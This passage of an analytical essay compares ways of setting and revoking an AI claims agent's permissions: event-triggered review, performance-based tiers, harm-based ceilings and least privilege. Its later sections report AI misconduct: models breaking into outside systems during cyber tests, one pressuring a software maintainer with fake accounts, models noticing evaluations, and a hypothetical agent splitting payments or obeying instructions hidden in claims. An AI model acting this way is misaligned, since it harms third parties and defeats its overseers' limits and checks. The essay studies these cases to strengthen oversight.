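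The rule did not change when the European Union revised the Act in 2026. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, replaced the third paragraph of Article 43 but not the fourth, which deals with substantial modification. The high-risk requirements were postponed and do not apply yet, so there is no record of how well the rule works.

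Like Shajari's scheme, the Act treats an assessment as evidence about the system as it was when assessed. But the Act's definition of a modification covers only changes to the AI system itself, whereas Shajari's scheme also covers changes in the system's environment. A wave of AI-generated photographs, for example, would not count as a modification of a claims agent, because the agent itself would be unchanged. The Act addresses such problems through separate duties to monitor systems in use.

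Even changes to the system can be hard to classify. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less obvious if the retailer retrains the software on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off changes no code, but it can still alter who gets an interview.

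The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer version. Whether that requires a new assessment depends partly on whether the first one anticipated it. A vendor that describes its system broadly in the first assessment can therefore make more changes later without a new one.

### Changes approved in advance

The AI Act explicitly allows one kind of advance approval. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications.

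American medical device law takes this idea further. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

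A similar plan for the claims agent might allow the vendor to retrain it every month on recent repair invoices. Each new version would have to settle at least 99% of a reserved set of claims correctly before it replaced the old one. The plan would not cover extending the agent to injury claims, which would need a new review.

American law limits these plans in two ways. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a poor device approved by promising to improve it. And when another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to an existing device, it must compare the product with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, so updates made under the plan, however many, do not change the standard for comparison.

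Advance approval partly addresses the complaint that event-based rules punish improvement. It works best for changes that someone can describe and test beforehand, such as retraining on more data of the same kind. A vendor can hardly specify in advance how a model that does not yet exist will handle a disputed repair bill.

### Changes that nobody sees

An event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it. Shajari concedes that an unobserved change leaves the old permission in force, and that the epoch number doesn't help because it changes only after the system has detected the event. This is a serious weakness where vendors can alter a model without telling their customers.

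The law offers limited help. CERRE finds that the AI Act contains little on how companies should notify one another of modifications, and does not appear to oblige a company that modifies someone else's system to inform the original provider. The European Union's July amendments strengthened the flow of information in the other direction. When a company becomes the new provider of a high-risk system by modifying it, the original provider must now share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. This would help a company that has rebuilt a vendor's system, but not one whose vendor has replaced the underlying model without telling it.

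Supporters of the event-based view can reply that customers should require notice in the contract or insist on a fixed version of the model. The Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs. Shajari adds a technical safeguard. If a checkpoint cannot confirm within a set period that its information is current, it must refuse the action or seek approval again. This is sensible, but it reintroduces a time limit, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

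Other changes have no clear date. The share of claims with AI-generated photographs may rise from 1% to 20% over a year without any one day on which the market changed. The insurer could set a threshold, as Shajari's trading agent loses authority when market volatility passes a stated level, but it would then have to measure that share continuously. The claims officer is a harder case because she forgets how to price a flooded kitchen through lack of practice, and no event marks the loss. A rule that treated 90 days without settling a claim as an event would be a recency rule.

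### Knowing which evidence is affected

Once the insurer notices a change, it must work out which test results depended on the old conditions. Shajari's software does this with a map that links each condition to the evidence it supports, and each piece of evidence to a conclusion and a permission. A person has to draw the map. If nobody recorded that the agent's test assumed last year's repair prices, a sharp rise in prices will leave the agent's permission unchanged.

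The dashboard scenario shows how such an omission could go unnoticed. The software ignored the new colours because the map did not link them to any evidence, and it would have ignored the repair prices for the same reason. Shajari accepts that the experiments do not show that the map is complete, and leaves finding missing links to future research.

Links between different companies' systems are especially easy to miss. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily alarms sound on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan approved in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the other systems were tested with the old estimates, so the ward alarms may become less reliable even though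 nobody has changed them.

A cautious organisation could instead review every change unless somebody has shown it to be harmless. Shajari's scheme already treats actions this way, since it blocks any consequential action that nobody has listed. Doing the same for changes would catch more of the missing links but require many more reviews.

Even with a complete map, a valid and applicable test result can overstate how well an agent performs on real claims, because an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. Shajari proposes a further condition, that evidence should be representative of real use, but the prototype cannot check it.

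### Too many small updates

The insurer can use its own figures to work out when frequent reviews become too expensive. If the costs and rate of decline are the same as before, and nine declines in ten again follow a change the insurer knows about, it can prevent those nine by testing every change before putting it to use. The tenth goes unnoticed until the next change prompts a test. With six changes a year at irregular times, testing costs $33 a day and the remaining declines cost about $8, for a total of $41, compared with $72 for the best fixed schedule.

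With 12 changes a year the total rises to $70, almost as much as the schedule costs. With weekly changes it is $286, four times the cost of the schedule. An insurer that updates its agent often therefore needs to either decide which changes require a full test or use smaller tests that cover only what each change could have affected. According to CERRE, the European Commission's general guidance on product rules takes the second approach and does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect.

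A review that automatically narrows permissions also makes sabotage possible. Someone who wanted to disrupt the insurer could submit many suspicious photographs, so that the agent lost its authority and honest claimants had to wait. Shajari recommends acting at once on clear evidence of a serious failure but seeking confirmation of more ambiguous signs. This reduces the risk of false alarms but delays the response to some real failures.

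Exempting small updates has its own risk because they add up. Ten updates that each raised the agent's error rate by 0.2 percentage points would take it from 1% to 3%, though none might look substantial. CERRE suggests that European regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would raise compliance costs. For this to work, the insurer would have to compare the current agent with the version that originally earned the permission, because comparing it with the previous version would show a difference of only 0.2 points each time.

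## The view that permissions should follow measured performance

An insurer wants its agent to pay the right amount on each claim. The age of the agent's last test and the version of its model matter only because they might affect those payments. People who favour performance-based permissions would therefore measure how accurate the payments are and widen or narrow the agent's permissions accordingly.

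This approach needs no list of possible causes. Even if nobody recorded that the agent's test assumed last year's repair prices, a reviewer can still see that the agent is underpaying for roofs. Measurement can also detect a slow decline with no clear starting date, and an agent keeps its permissions if its new model works as well as the old one. The evidence also stays current. A claims officer who checks ten claims a day will check 540 recent claims in 54 days, slightly more than the 500 past claims in the insurer's periodic test.

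### Promotion and demotion in the Digital Apprentice

Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo set out precise rules of this kind in *The Digital Apprentice*. Each of an agent's skills sits at one of four tiers.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the claims officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Watch, without producing anything | Settles the claims herself |
| L0 | Draft settlements in isolation | Reviews every draft |
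| L1 | Prepare payments for release | Approves each payment before it goes out |
| L2 | Pay claims alone, under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

To move from Pre-L0 to L0, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on its correction rate over a "window" of consecutive outputs.

The agent qualifies for promotion if its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed ceiling. If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must also reach a minimum quality score. A person must then authorise the promotion. For example, with windows of 200 claims and a ceiling of 1%, an agent with successive correction rates of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% would qualify after the fourth window.

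An agent that never needed correcting would not qualify, because its correction rate would be zero in every window and could not fall. An agent with a steady true rate of 1% would meet the improvement condition about 40% of the time by luck, because its measured rate would vary from window to window. A bad spell would even help an agent qualify, since it would give the agent a high rate to improve on. The obvious fix is to drop the improvement condition once the rate is under the ceiling.

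This flaw also affects contraction, because a demoted agent must meet the same conditions to get its tier back. An agent automatically loses its tier if its correction rate rises above a separate threshold or its cases become too unlike those it has handled before. An agent with no corrections could therefore lose its tier because its cases changed, and then be unable to regain it.

A correction rate can rise because the agent has become worse, but Weber and Taneja list two other explanations, that the human expert has changed approach or that the scoring criteria have changed. If the insurer adopts a stricter rule on depreciation, the officer will start correcting settlements she would have accepted last month. The insurer should then teach the agent the new rule. If the agent has become worse, the insurer should instead restore its earlier version and review it more often. Automatic demotion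 limits the harm before anyone has worked out which explanation is right.

The correction rate also becomes harder to interpret as the agent moves up a level, because the officer reviews every claim at L0 but only exceptions at L2. If the agent errs on 5% of claims and she reviews one in ten at random, she can correct at most 0.5% of the total. The insurer should therefore divide her corrections by the number of claims she reviewed. Otherwise the rate will fall merely because she reviews fewer claims.

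### Why only promotion waits for a person

If the insurer demotes a good agent by mistake, the officer has to approve some payments that the agent could have made alone, and a manager can reverse the decision the next day. Promoting a bad agent by mistake lets money go out that the insurer may never recover. It therefore makes sense to demote quickly on weak evidence and to take more care before promoting.

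The evidence for promotion is also easier to misread because, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge, a careless reviewer can produce a low correction rate. A high rate at least means somebody looked at the work and found faults. A person deciding on a promotion can ask how closely the reviewer has been checking, and will have to answer for the decision if it goes wrong.

By contrast, a human must normally approve reductions in Sato's trust scores as well as increases. That protects against false alarms, but an agent that starts making errors on Friday evening might keep its limit until Monday.

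Automatic demotion is safe only if somebody can take over the work. If the claims agent drops from L2 to L1, the officer has 100 payments a day to approve, and if she rushes them the demotion achieves little. This gives her a reason not to correct the agent, because each correction, though it teaches the agent something, also counts towards a demotion that would add to her workload. An insurer could weaken this incentive by having someone else review the sample that determines the agent's tier.

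### What the pilot tested

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot in which one AI model wrote answers and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as grounding in the source material and whether the answer offered a clear next step. Each arm had 40 to 60 prompts. The mean score was 0.717 with plain retrieval from a collection of professional documents, and 0.957 after the software had turned the documents into guidance on the expert's methods and style.

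The prompts then moved to a new topic, and the mean fell to 0.930. Switching to a method that combines several candidate answers brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests, so a fall and recovery of 0.027 could be due to chance. The answers were also scored before any human had checked them.

The pilot tested a change of method, and nobody promoted or demoted an agent, so even a larger pilot of this design would provide little evidence about permissions. Its results do show that an average can mask a low score. On the new topic, the score for offering a clear next step was only 0.770, although the mean of all six qualities was still 0.930. A permission that depended on the mean alone might not have changed.

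### A commercial design

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a similar system. The software scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
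| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To be promoted, it must keep its score above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window, but it can be demoted at once. Safety has its own minimum, so an agent can't make up for dangerous behaviour by being fast and accurate.

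Accuracy has no such minimum. With the suggested weights, an agent with 64% accuracy and full marks on everything else would score 91, enough for full access. If it got every task wrong, it would score 75 and remain "trusted". In practice, repeated errors would probably lower its other scores too. For instance, if human operators rejected 30% of its proposed actions, its safety score could not exceed 70. AWS also presents the weights as a template that customers can change. An insurer should add a minimum for accuracy, since the agent's only job is to pay the right amount.

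The system enforces each tier through a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks every request against the current permissions, so a demoted agent cannot exceed its new limits. If the safety score falls below the minimum, the system also reinstalls the last version known to be stable. That helps if an update caused the problem, but an older version may do no better if the claims themselves have changed.

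This design uses tests before release as well as live performance. Each change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers the tests, and a single unauthorised use of a tool in the hostile test cases blocks the new version. In that respect AWS also follows the event-based view. A system that only measured live work would find a new version's faults only after it had made mistakes with real customers. AWS reports no results from agents working under the scheme, so it can so far be judged only as a design.

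### How hospitals review doctors

American hospitals have tied doctors' privileges, which are permissions to provide particular kinds of care, to measured performance for nearly two decades. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, says in *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* that a hospital must review the data on each doctor at least once a year and decide whether to continue, limit or revoke existing privileges. The data can include infection rates, patient complaints and checks of medical records.

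A worrying result can lead to a focused review, in which colleagues examine how the doctor performs a particular task over a set period. Stony Brook Medicine's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE) Policy* treats the continuing review as a screen for possible problems and the focused review as a check on whether the problem is real. Every new privilege also starts with a focused review, and the Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for board certification, experience or reputation. AWS similarly puts every new agent on probation.

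When a doctor performs a procedure too rarely for a hospital to judge the results, the hospital may add data from another hospital where the doctor holds the same privilege, if it checks that the data are relevant, recent and accurate. King and Plewa, in *Credentialing and Privileging Provider Profiling*, list a low number of procedures as a possible trigger for a focused review, especially when no data are available. Another trigger is a result below a set threshold, often by two standard deviations, a gap that chance seldom produces. Similarly, if an insurer's agent has settled only two house fire claims in the past year, the insurer should treat the lack of evidence as a reason to check its work on the next few.

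### Whether the reviews find poor performers

The evidence that continuing review finds poor doctors is weak. In *The Joint Commission's Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation Process*, Donnelly, Podberesky and colleagues (2024) studied six large American health systems with 12,854 doctors and other practitioners under review. According to *Review of Article*, a summary by a law firm that defends doctors, none of them lost a privilege or had one limited in 2022 because of continuing review alone. The reviews cost about $50 per practitioner a year, which Donnelly and colleagues scaled up to $79 million nationally. These figures are the health systems' own estimates, and we can't tell from them whether being watched made anyone more careful.

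The yield may be poor partly because the outcomes hospitals measure are too rare. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined the death rates that the National Health Service published for individual surgeons in Britain. The median surgeon had performed 55 colon cancer operations in three years, and about 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. With that many operations, there was only about a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon whose true death rate was three times the national rate. Across six kinds of operation, all but one surgeon had passed as acceptable. Harrison and colleagues concluded that a normal death rate is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance, and recommended continuously monitoring more common outcomes.

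American data suggest the same. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites a study of 2,724 physicians in 51 Illinois hospitals in which the measures of surgeons' results had a median reliability of 0.1. On this scale, 0 means chance explains all the measured differences between surgeons and 1 means it explains none.

This problem is less serious for the claims agent's routine work, because the agent settles more claims in a day than the median surgeon performed colon cancer operations in three years. It still applies to rare claims such as house fires, where a single mistake can also cost the most.

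Measuring many cases doesn't help if the wrong person controls the measurements. *Pathology Oversight Failures at the Veterans Health Care System of the Ozarks* (2021), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes a hospital pathologist who made more than 3,000 errors in almost 34,000 cases over 12 years, an error rate of about 9%. The normal rate for pathologists is 0.7%, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Veterans Affairs leaders in Arkansas allowed impaired pathologist to harm hundreds* (2021). Hospital policy required a second pathologist to recheck a tenth of his cases, a sample that should have contained about 300 errors.

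Yet the committee responsible for reporting major errors, which the pathologist chaired, recorded none between November 2009 and September 2017, and the hospital kept renewing his privileges. A subordinate rechecked his cases and passed on the results by sticky note, so the pathologist could change or ignore them. An insurer would run a similar risk if it let the agent's vendor compile the correction rate or the agent edit its own log.

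Many hospitals also measure the wrong things. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) reports that, of the ten medical-staff requirements the Commission's inspectors most often found hospitals breaching in 2025, three concerned continuing review. Some hospitals judged doctors in every specialty by general figures such as length of stay and how promptly they completed their records. Others relied on a department chief's opinion, or had no data on doctors who seldom worked there. An insurer that scored its agent on speed and complete paperwork would make the same mistake.

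Measurement can also change the work being measured. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* describes a small survey of physicians about focused review, in which 57% said they avoided complex cases and only 4.2% saw benefits. The title suggests a bias against such reviews, but the incentive to avoid hard cases is real. An agent could likewise lower its correction rate by passing every difficult claim to the officer. The insurer should therefore track how many claims the agent hands over and compare its results on claims of similar difficulty.

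None of this tests whether performance-based permissions make care safer. King and Plewa found no studies of how peer evaluation affects patient outcomes.

### How far to contract

Once the measurements show a decline, the insurer must decide which permissions to narrow. The Digital Apprentice demotes one skill at a time, whereas AWS gives the whole agent a single score. Demoting a single skill is better if the agent has started to misjudge water damage but still handles windscreens well. If it has started to misread decimal points on invoices, every skill that uses invoices is in doubt, including those with too few recent claims to show a rise in errors. A sensible default is to demote the skill in which the errors appeared, and to extend the demotion to any others that turn out to share the cause.

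The insurer must also choose between a small reduction and a full stop. *Veterans Health Care* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that American veterans' hospitals base this choice on the danger to patients. If a practitioner might pose an imminent danger, the hospital should suspend some or all privileges while it investigates. If the concern can be addressed without risk to patients, the practitioner keeps working under a focused review and has a chance to improve. After a review, the hospital can limit one privilege, such as prescribing, or revoke them all.

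For the claims agent, a rise in errors from 1% to 2% might justify cutting the limit from $5,000 to $1,000. If the agent began obeying instructions hidden in claimants' documents, the insurer should stop all the agent's payments at once. AWS provides an emergency stop for such cases, which blocks every use of a tool, typically within seconds. An advantage of a partial reduction is that the agent keeps producing work for the officer to judge. After a full stop, the insurer needs other evidence, such as drafts or past claims, before it can let the agent return.

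Suspensions also have to be enforced. GAO examined 104 practitioners with possible problems at five veterans' hospitals and found that one hospital had suspended all of a practitioner's privileges but let that person keep treating patients. Software can enforce a suspension more reliably than a memo can, if the payment system itself checks the agent's current limit.

### When to contract, and when to restore

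Acting on the first bad result catches declines early but also penalises people who were only unlucky. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* describes an English programme that checks how often radiologists refer patients for further investigation. Some radiologists exceeded the referral limit in one quarter, often only slightly, and returned to normal in the next. The programme therefore gives a radiologist feedback after one quarter over the limit but takes formal action only after two in a row. An insurer could apply the same rule to a small rise in ordinary errors, but not to a serious safety failure.

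If an agent loses and regains a permission at the same error rate, small fluctuations can make the permission flip back and forth. Engineers avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for regaining the permission than for losing it, which is called hysteresis. In the AWS design, an agent needs a score of 76 to enter the "trusted" tier but keeps it until its score falls to 71, the bottom of the range.

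The table shows how this might work for the claims agent. Under the single-threshold rule, the agent may pay claims alone only when its correction rate for the month is 2% or less. Under the two-threshold rule, it loses the permission above 2% and regains it only below 1%, with a manager's approval.

| Month | Correction rate | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | Keeps permission | Keeps permission |
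| 2 | 2.1% | Loses it | Loses it |
| 3 | 1.9% | Regains it | Still without it |
| 4 | 2.2% | Loses it again | Still without it |
| 5 | 1.9% | Regains it again | Still without it |
| 6 | 0.9% | Keeps it | Regains it |

The single threshold changes the permission four times in six months, largely because of differences that may be due to chance, while the pair of thresholds changes it twice. The Digital Apprentice also has separate limits for promotion and demotion, but it gives no values for them and requires no gap between them. An organisation that set both at 2% would have little protection against repeated changes, except that a person must approve each return of the permission.

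One drawback of a gap between the error rates for losing and regaining permissions is that two agents that both err on 1.5% of claims would have different permissions if only one had briefly exceeded 2% last spring. A wider gap also makes a recovered agent wait longer and gives the officer more work in the meantime. The insurer can shorten the wait by running a focused review as soon as it has repaired the fault, rather than leaving the agent to rebuild its record month by month.

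## The view that a good record should not widen high-stakes permissions

Suppose the claims agent works for a year under its $5,000 limit and errs on 1% of about 25,000 claims. A system that gives the whole agent a single score, as the AWS design does, could treat that record as a reason to widen all its permissions. People who hold the fourth view would give the record no weight when deciding whether the agent may pay a claim for a burnt-down house on its own. They would ask how much one mistake could cost, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it, and a year of small payments doesn't change those answers. They would also contract a permission if the possible harm grew, even if the agent remained just as competent.

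### More at stake, less evidence

Whether the officer should review a claim before payment depends on what the review costs and what it saves. If the agent's error rate is p, the officer catches a share r of errors and each error costs L, a review saves p × r × L on average. A review that costs c is therefore worth doing when

p > c/(rL)

Suppose the officer's time costs $60 an hour and she catches eight errors in ten.

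| | Small claim | House fire |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost of review | $10 | $360 |
| Cost of an error | $250 | $200,000 |
| Agent error rate above which review pays | 5% | 0.225% |

The agent's 1% error rate is well below 5%, so the insurer is right to let it pay small claims without review. To be allowed to pay house fire claims without review, it would have to err on fewer than one in 444. Showing that would take more than a thousand house fire claims without a mistake, and the insurer may see a dozen a year. The more a mistake costs, the lower the error rate must be, and there are usually fewer cases from which to measure it. Small claims cannot substitute for the missing cases, because assessing a cracked windscreen never involves checking for arson or working out what was in a destroyed wardrobe.

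A clean record can also contain a severe failure that nobody has found. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

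### Competence and intent

A bookkeeper who plans to steal has reason to keep perfect accounts until a payment worth stealing arrives. Ten years of perfect accounts are therefore good evidence that a bookkeeper can do the job, but much weaker evidence of what he would do with a larger sum. This is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which the person who does a task may want something different from the person who assigned it.

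Tomašev and colleagues doubt that most current AI agents have hidden agendas of this sort, but they point out that an agent can also meet its stated objective in ways its designers never wanted. If the insurer rewarded its agent for closing claims quickly, the agent might split a $9,000 payment into two of $4,500 to avoid waiting for approval. This would evade the agent's limit without changing its correction rate, because both amounts would be right.

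A test in July 2026 showed that a skilled model can lack restraint. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted.

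Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. An insurer that quizzed its agent on the payment rules could be misled in the same way, since an agent may state a rule correctly and still break it.

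The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate of nine in 43 can't be used to estimate how often a claims agent would misbehave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and the same principle applies to claims agents. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above $5,000, whatever the agent is trying to do.

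### Records earned under observation

An agent's record may also depend on whether it thought somebody was watching. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

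This does not show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A model can notice a test without acting differently because of it, which is why the blogger cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether that awareness made the choices better or worse. It could make them worse, since in the replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 frequently argued, on bad grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation.

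The 96% figure shows that AISI saw very little of how Mythos 5.2 behaves when the possibility of a test does not come up. An organisation that grants permissions based on such results assumes that the model would act the same way in ordinary work.

This doubt applies less to the claims agent's record on small payments. The officer can pick her sample at random after the payments are made, so the agent cannot behave well only on the claims she will check. Above $5,000, however, she reviews every claim, and the agent may be able to tell. If the insurer raised the limit to $20,000 because the agent's drafts for larger claims had been good, it would be using a record made entirely under review to justify removing that review.

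### When safety rests on limited ability

Some actors have a harmless record because they could not do much harm. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (aims or behaviour that their developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and did not think it came close to ruling out misalignment.

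METR did not conclude that the models were misaligned, and a judgement about catastrophes has little bearing on how often a claims agent misprices a carpet. The reasoning matters when a permission outlasts the model it was granted to. If the permission is safe because the agent isn't able to do much damage with it, a more capable replacement removes that reason for granting it, even if the error rate on small claims falls from 1% to 0.5%. A performance-based rule would favour expanding the permission, but on the harm-based view the insurer should keep it as it is, or narrow it, until somebody has worked out what the new model could do with the same access.

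Limited ability may not be reassuring for long. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Even METR gives a good record some weight. METR (2025) judged the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4 to be low, relying on experience with previous models as well as the model's limited capabilities. METR (2026) drew part of its confidence in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, from weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is evidence about the conditions it covers, but would be a poor guide to a model with new abilities or wider access.

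### What an organisation will answer for

Haining Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil built the harm-based view into a review procedure, which they describe in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Every agent gets a capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it can do and an allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, for what the company lets it do.

| Allowed level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
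| A1 | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
| A2 | Advise, while people take every action |
| A3 | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or some other protection |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step |
| A5 | Run operations within policies that people have set beforehand |

The capability level sets the highest permission worth considering, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the company can accept the risk at a given level, based on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the agent.

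ExxonMobil gives two working agents less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4 but works at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers in oil and gas fields. It is capable of A3 but may only give advice, because nobody can check its answers against an independent source or undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

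Under this procedure, a permission can expand even if the agent has not improved. If the claims agent's bank started letting the insurer recall payments for 24 hours, a wrong payment would do less damage and the insurer could reasonably raise the limit. If the bank withdrew the service, the limit should come down again, even though the agent's error rate had not changed.

Zheng and colleagues present the two agents as evidence that the framework manages risk effectively, but give no error or accident figures for either. Their examples show only that a company can apply the ratings. They also leave the hardest question, whether a risk is acceptable, to the company's existing questionnaires. They do not exclude the record altogether, since they expect a company to raise an agent's level as the company becomes more confident and better able to reverse mistakes.

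### Least privilege

An older rule in computer security sets permissions without regard to past performance. The principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, gives a program or user only the access its current task needs. Under this rule, the claims agent handling a burst pipe could read that customer's policy and repair invoice and pay that customer. It could not open anyone else's medical reports or change the bank details on file, and its access would end when the claim closed.

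Under this rule, permissions contract many times a day without anyone having to judge the agent first. A year without mistakes does not widen them, because a burst-pipe claim still requires the same permissions. If a claimant hid instructions in an invoice and the agent obeyed them, the rule would also limit the damage to that claim.

Least privilege limits access to what a task requires, but some tasks require dangerous access. An agent that settles house-fire claims must be able to pay out several hundred thousand dollars, so the principle would allow it. An insurer that wants a person to decide those claims needs a separate limit based on harm. The insurer also has to work out in advance what access each task requires, and if it grants too little, the agent will get stuck halfway through honest claims.

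### What fixed limits cost

A limit set too low wastes the officer's time. Suppose ten claims a day fall just above $5,000, each review takes her half an hour and costs $30, and each error costs $1,500. If the agent errs on 1% of these claims, as it does on smaller ones, and she catches eight errors in ten, each review saves $12 on average. The insurer loses $18 a claim, or $45,000 over a working year of 250 days, and the claimants wait longer for their money.

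Limits that block routine work also tempt people to bypass them. An officer with a long queue may approve payments without reading them, or tell the agent to pay a large claim in two parts. A written limit of $8,000 with random checks would be safer than a $5,000 limit where the officer approves every larger payment unread, because the insurer would at least know which payments nobody had examined.

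A fixed limit also requires evidence. Choosing $5,000 over $50,000 takes estimates of how costly errors are, how often they happen and how many a reviewer catches. The last estimate is the most problematic because a harm-based limit sends the most expensive claims to the officer, whose competence the insurer has never tested. She may now catch only four errors in ten on house fires, half as many as the insurer thinks. If she decides those claims without the agent and has become less accurate than the agent, the limit leads to more errors.

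Tomašev and colleagues favour adaptive oversight, but they want tighter control over irreversible actions, such as a financial trade, than over drafts. The two positions are compatible if the insurer sets the limit for each kind of action and revises it when the possible harm changes.

### A ceiling with earned permissions beneath it

The views combine most easily if the insurer sets two limits and applies the lower one:

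permission = the lower of (ceiling set by possible harm, limit earned by the record)

Shajari's trading software has a human-set ceiling of this kind. For the claims agent, the two limits might look like this.

| Action | Ceiling, whatever the record | What the record can change |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for windscreens | $2,000 a claim | The share of payments the officer checks afterwards |
| Paying for burst pipes | $10,000 a claim | The agent's own limit, which starts at $1,000 |
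| Settling house fires | Drafts only | Whether the agent may prepare drafts at all |
| Changing a customer's bank details | Never | Nothing |

Below the ceiling, the insurer can apply the other three views as it likes. The burst-pipe limit can lapse when the last test is too old, fall when the vendor replaces the model, and change with the correction rate in between. None of these rules can raise the limit above $10,000, which restricts the damage that a faulty monitor or a lucky run of claims can cause.

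People disagree about whether a good record should ever raise the ceiling. The strict view is that it should not, and that only a change in the possible harm or in who will answer for it could justify raising it. By the arithmetic above, a long enough record on house-fire claims could in principle justify letting the agent settle them alone, provided the record came from unreviewed work on similar fires. The insurer cannot collect that record without first taking the risk that the ceiling is meant to prevent, but it could gather some of the evidence by having the agent and the officer work out settlements for the same claims separately and comparing the results.

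A limit on each payment also does not limit the total. If the insurer raised the agent's volume to 400 claims a day and kept the $5,000 limit, the most the agent could pay out in a day would rise from $500,000 to $2 million. To limit the harm, the insurer therefore also needs a cap on the daily total and a cap on what any one claimant can receive. The cap per claimant would also stop the agent from getting around the $5,000 limit by splitting a payment in two.

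## How fast unused human skill fades

A harm-based ceiling sends house-fire claims to the claims officer, and demoting the agent sends her its whole workload. In both cases the insurer relies on skills she has not used for two years. Recency rules also depend on someone being able to estimate how fast such skills fade. Psychologists have measured forgetting since 1880, at first with lists of meaningless syllables.

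### Forgetting and savings

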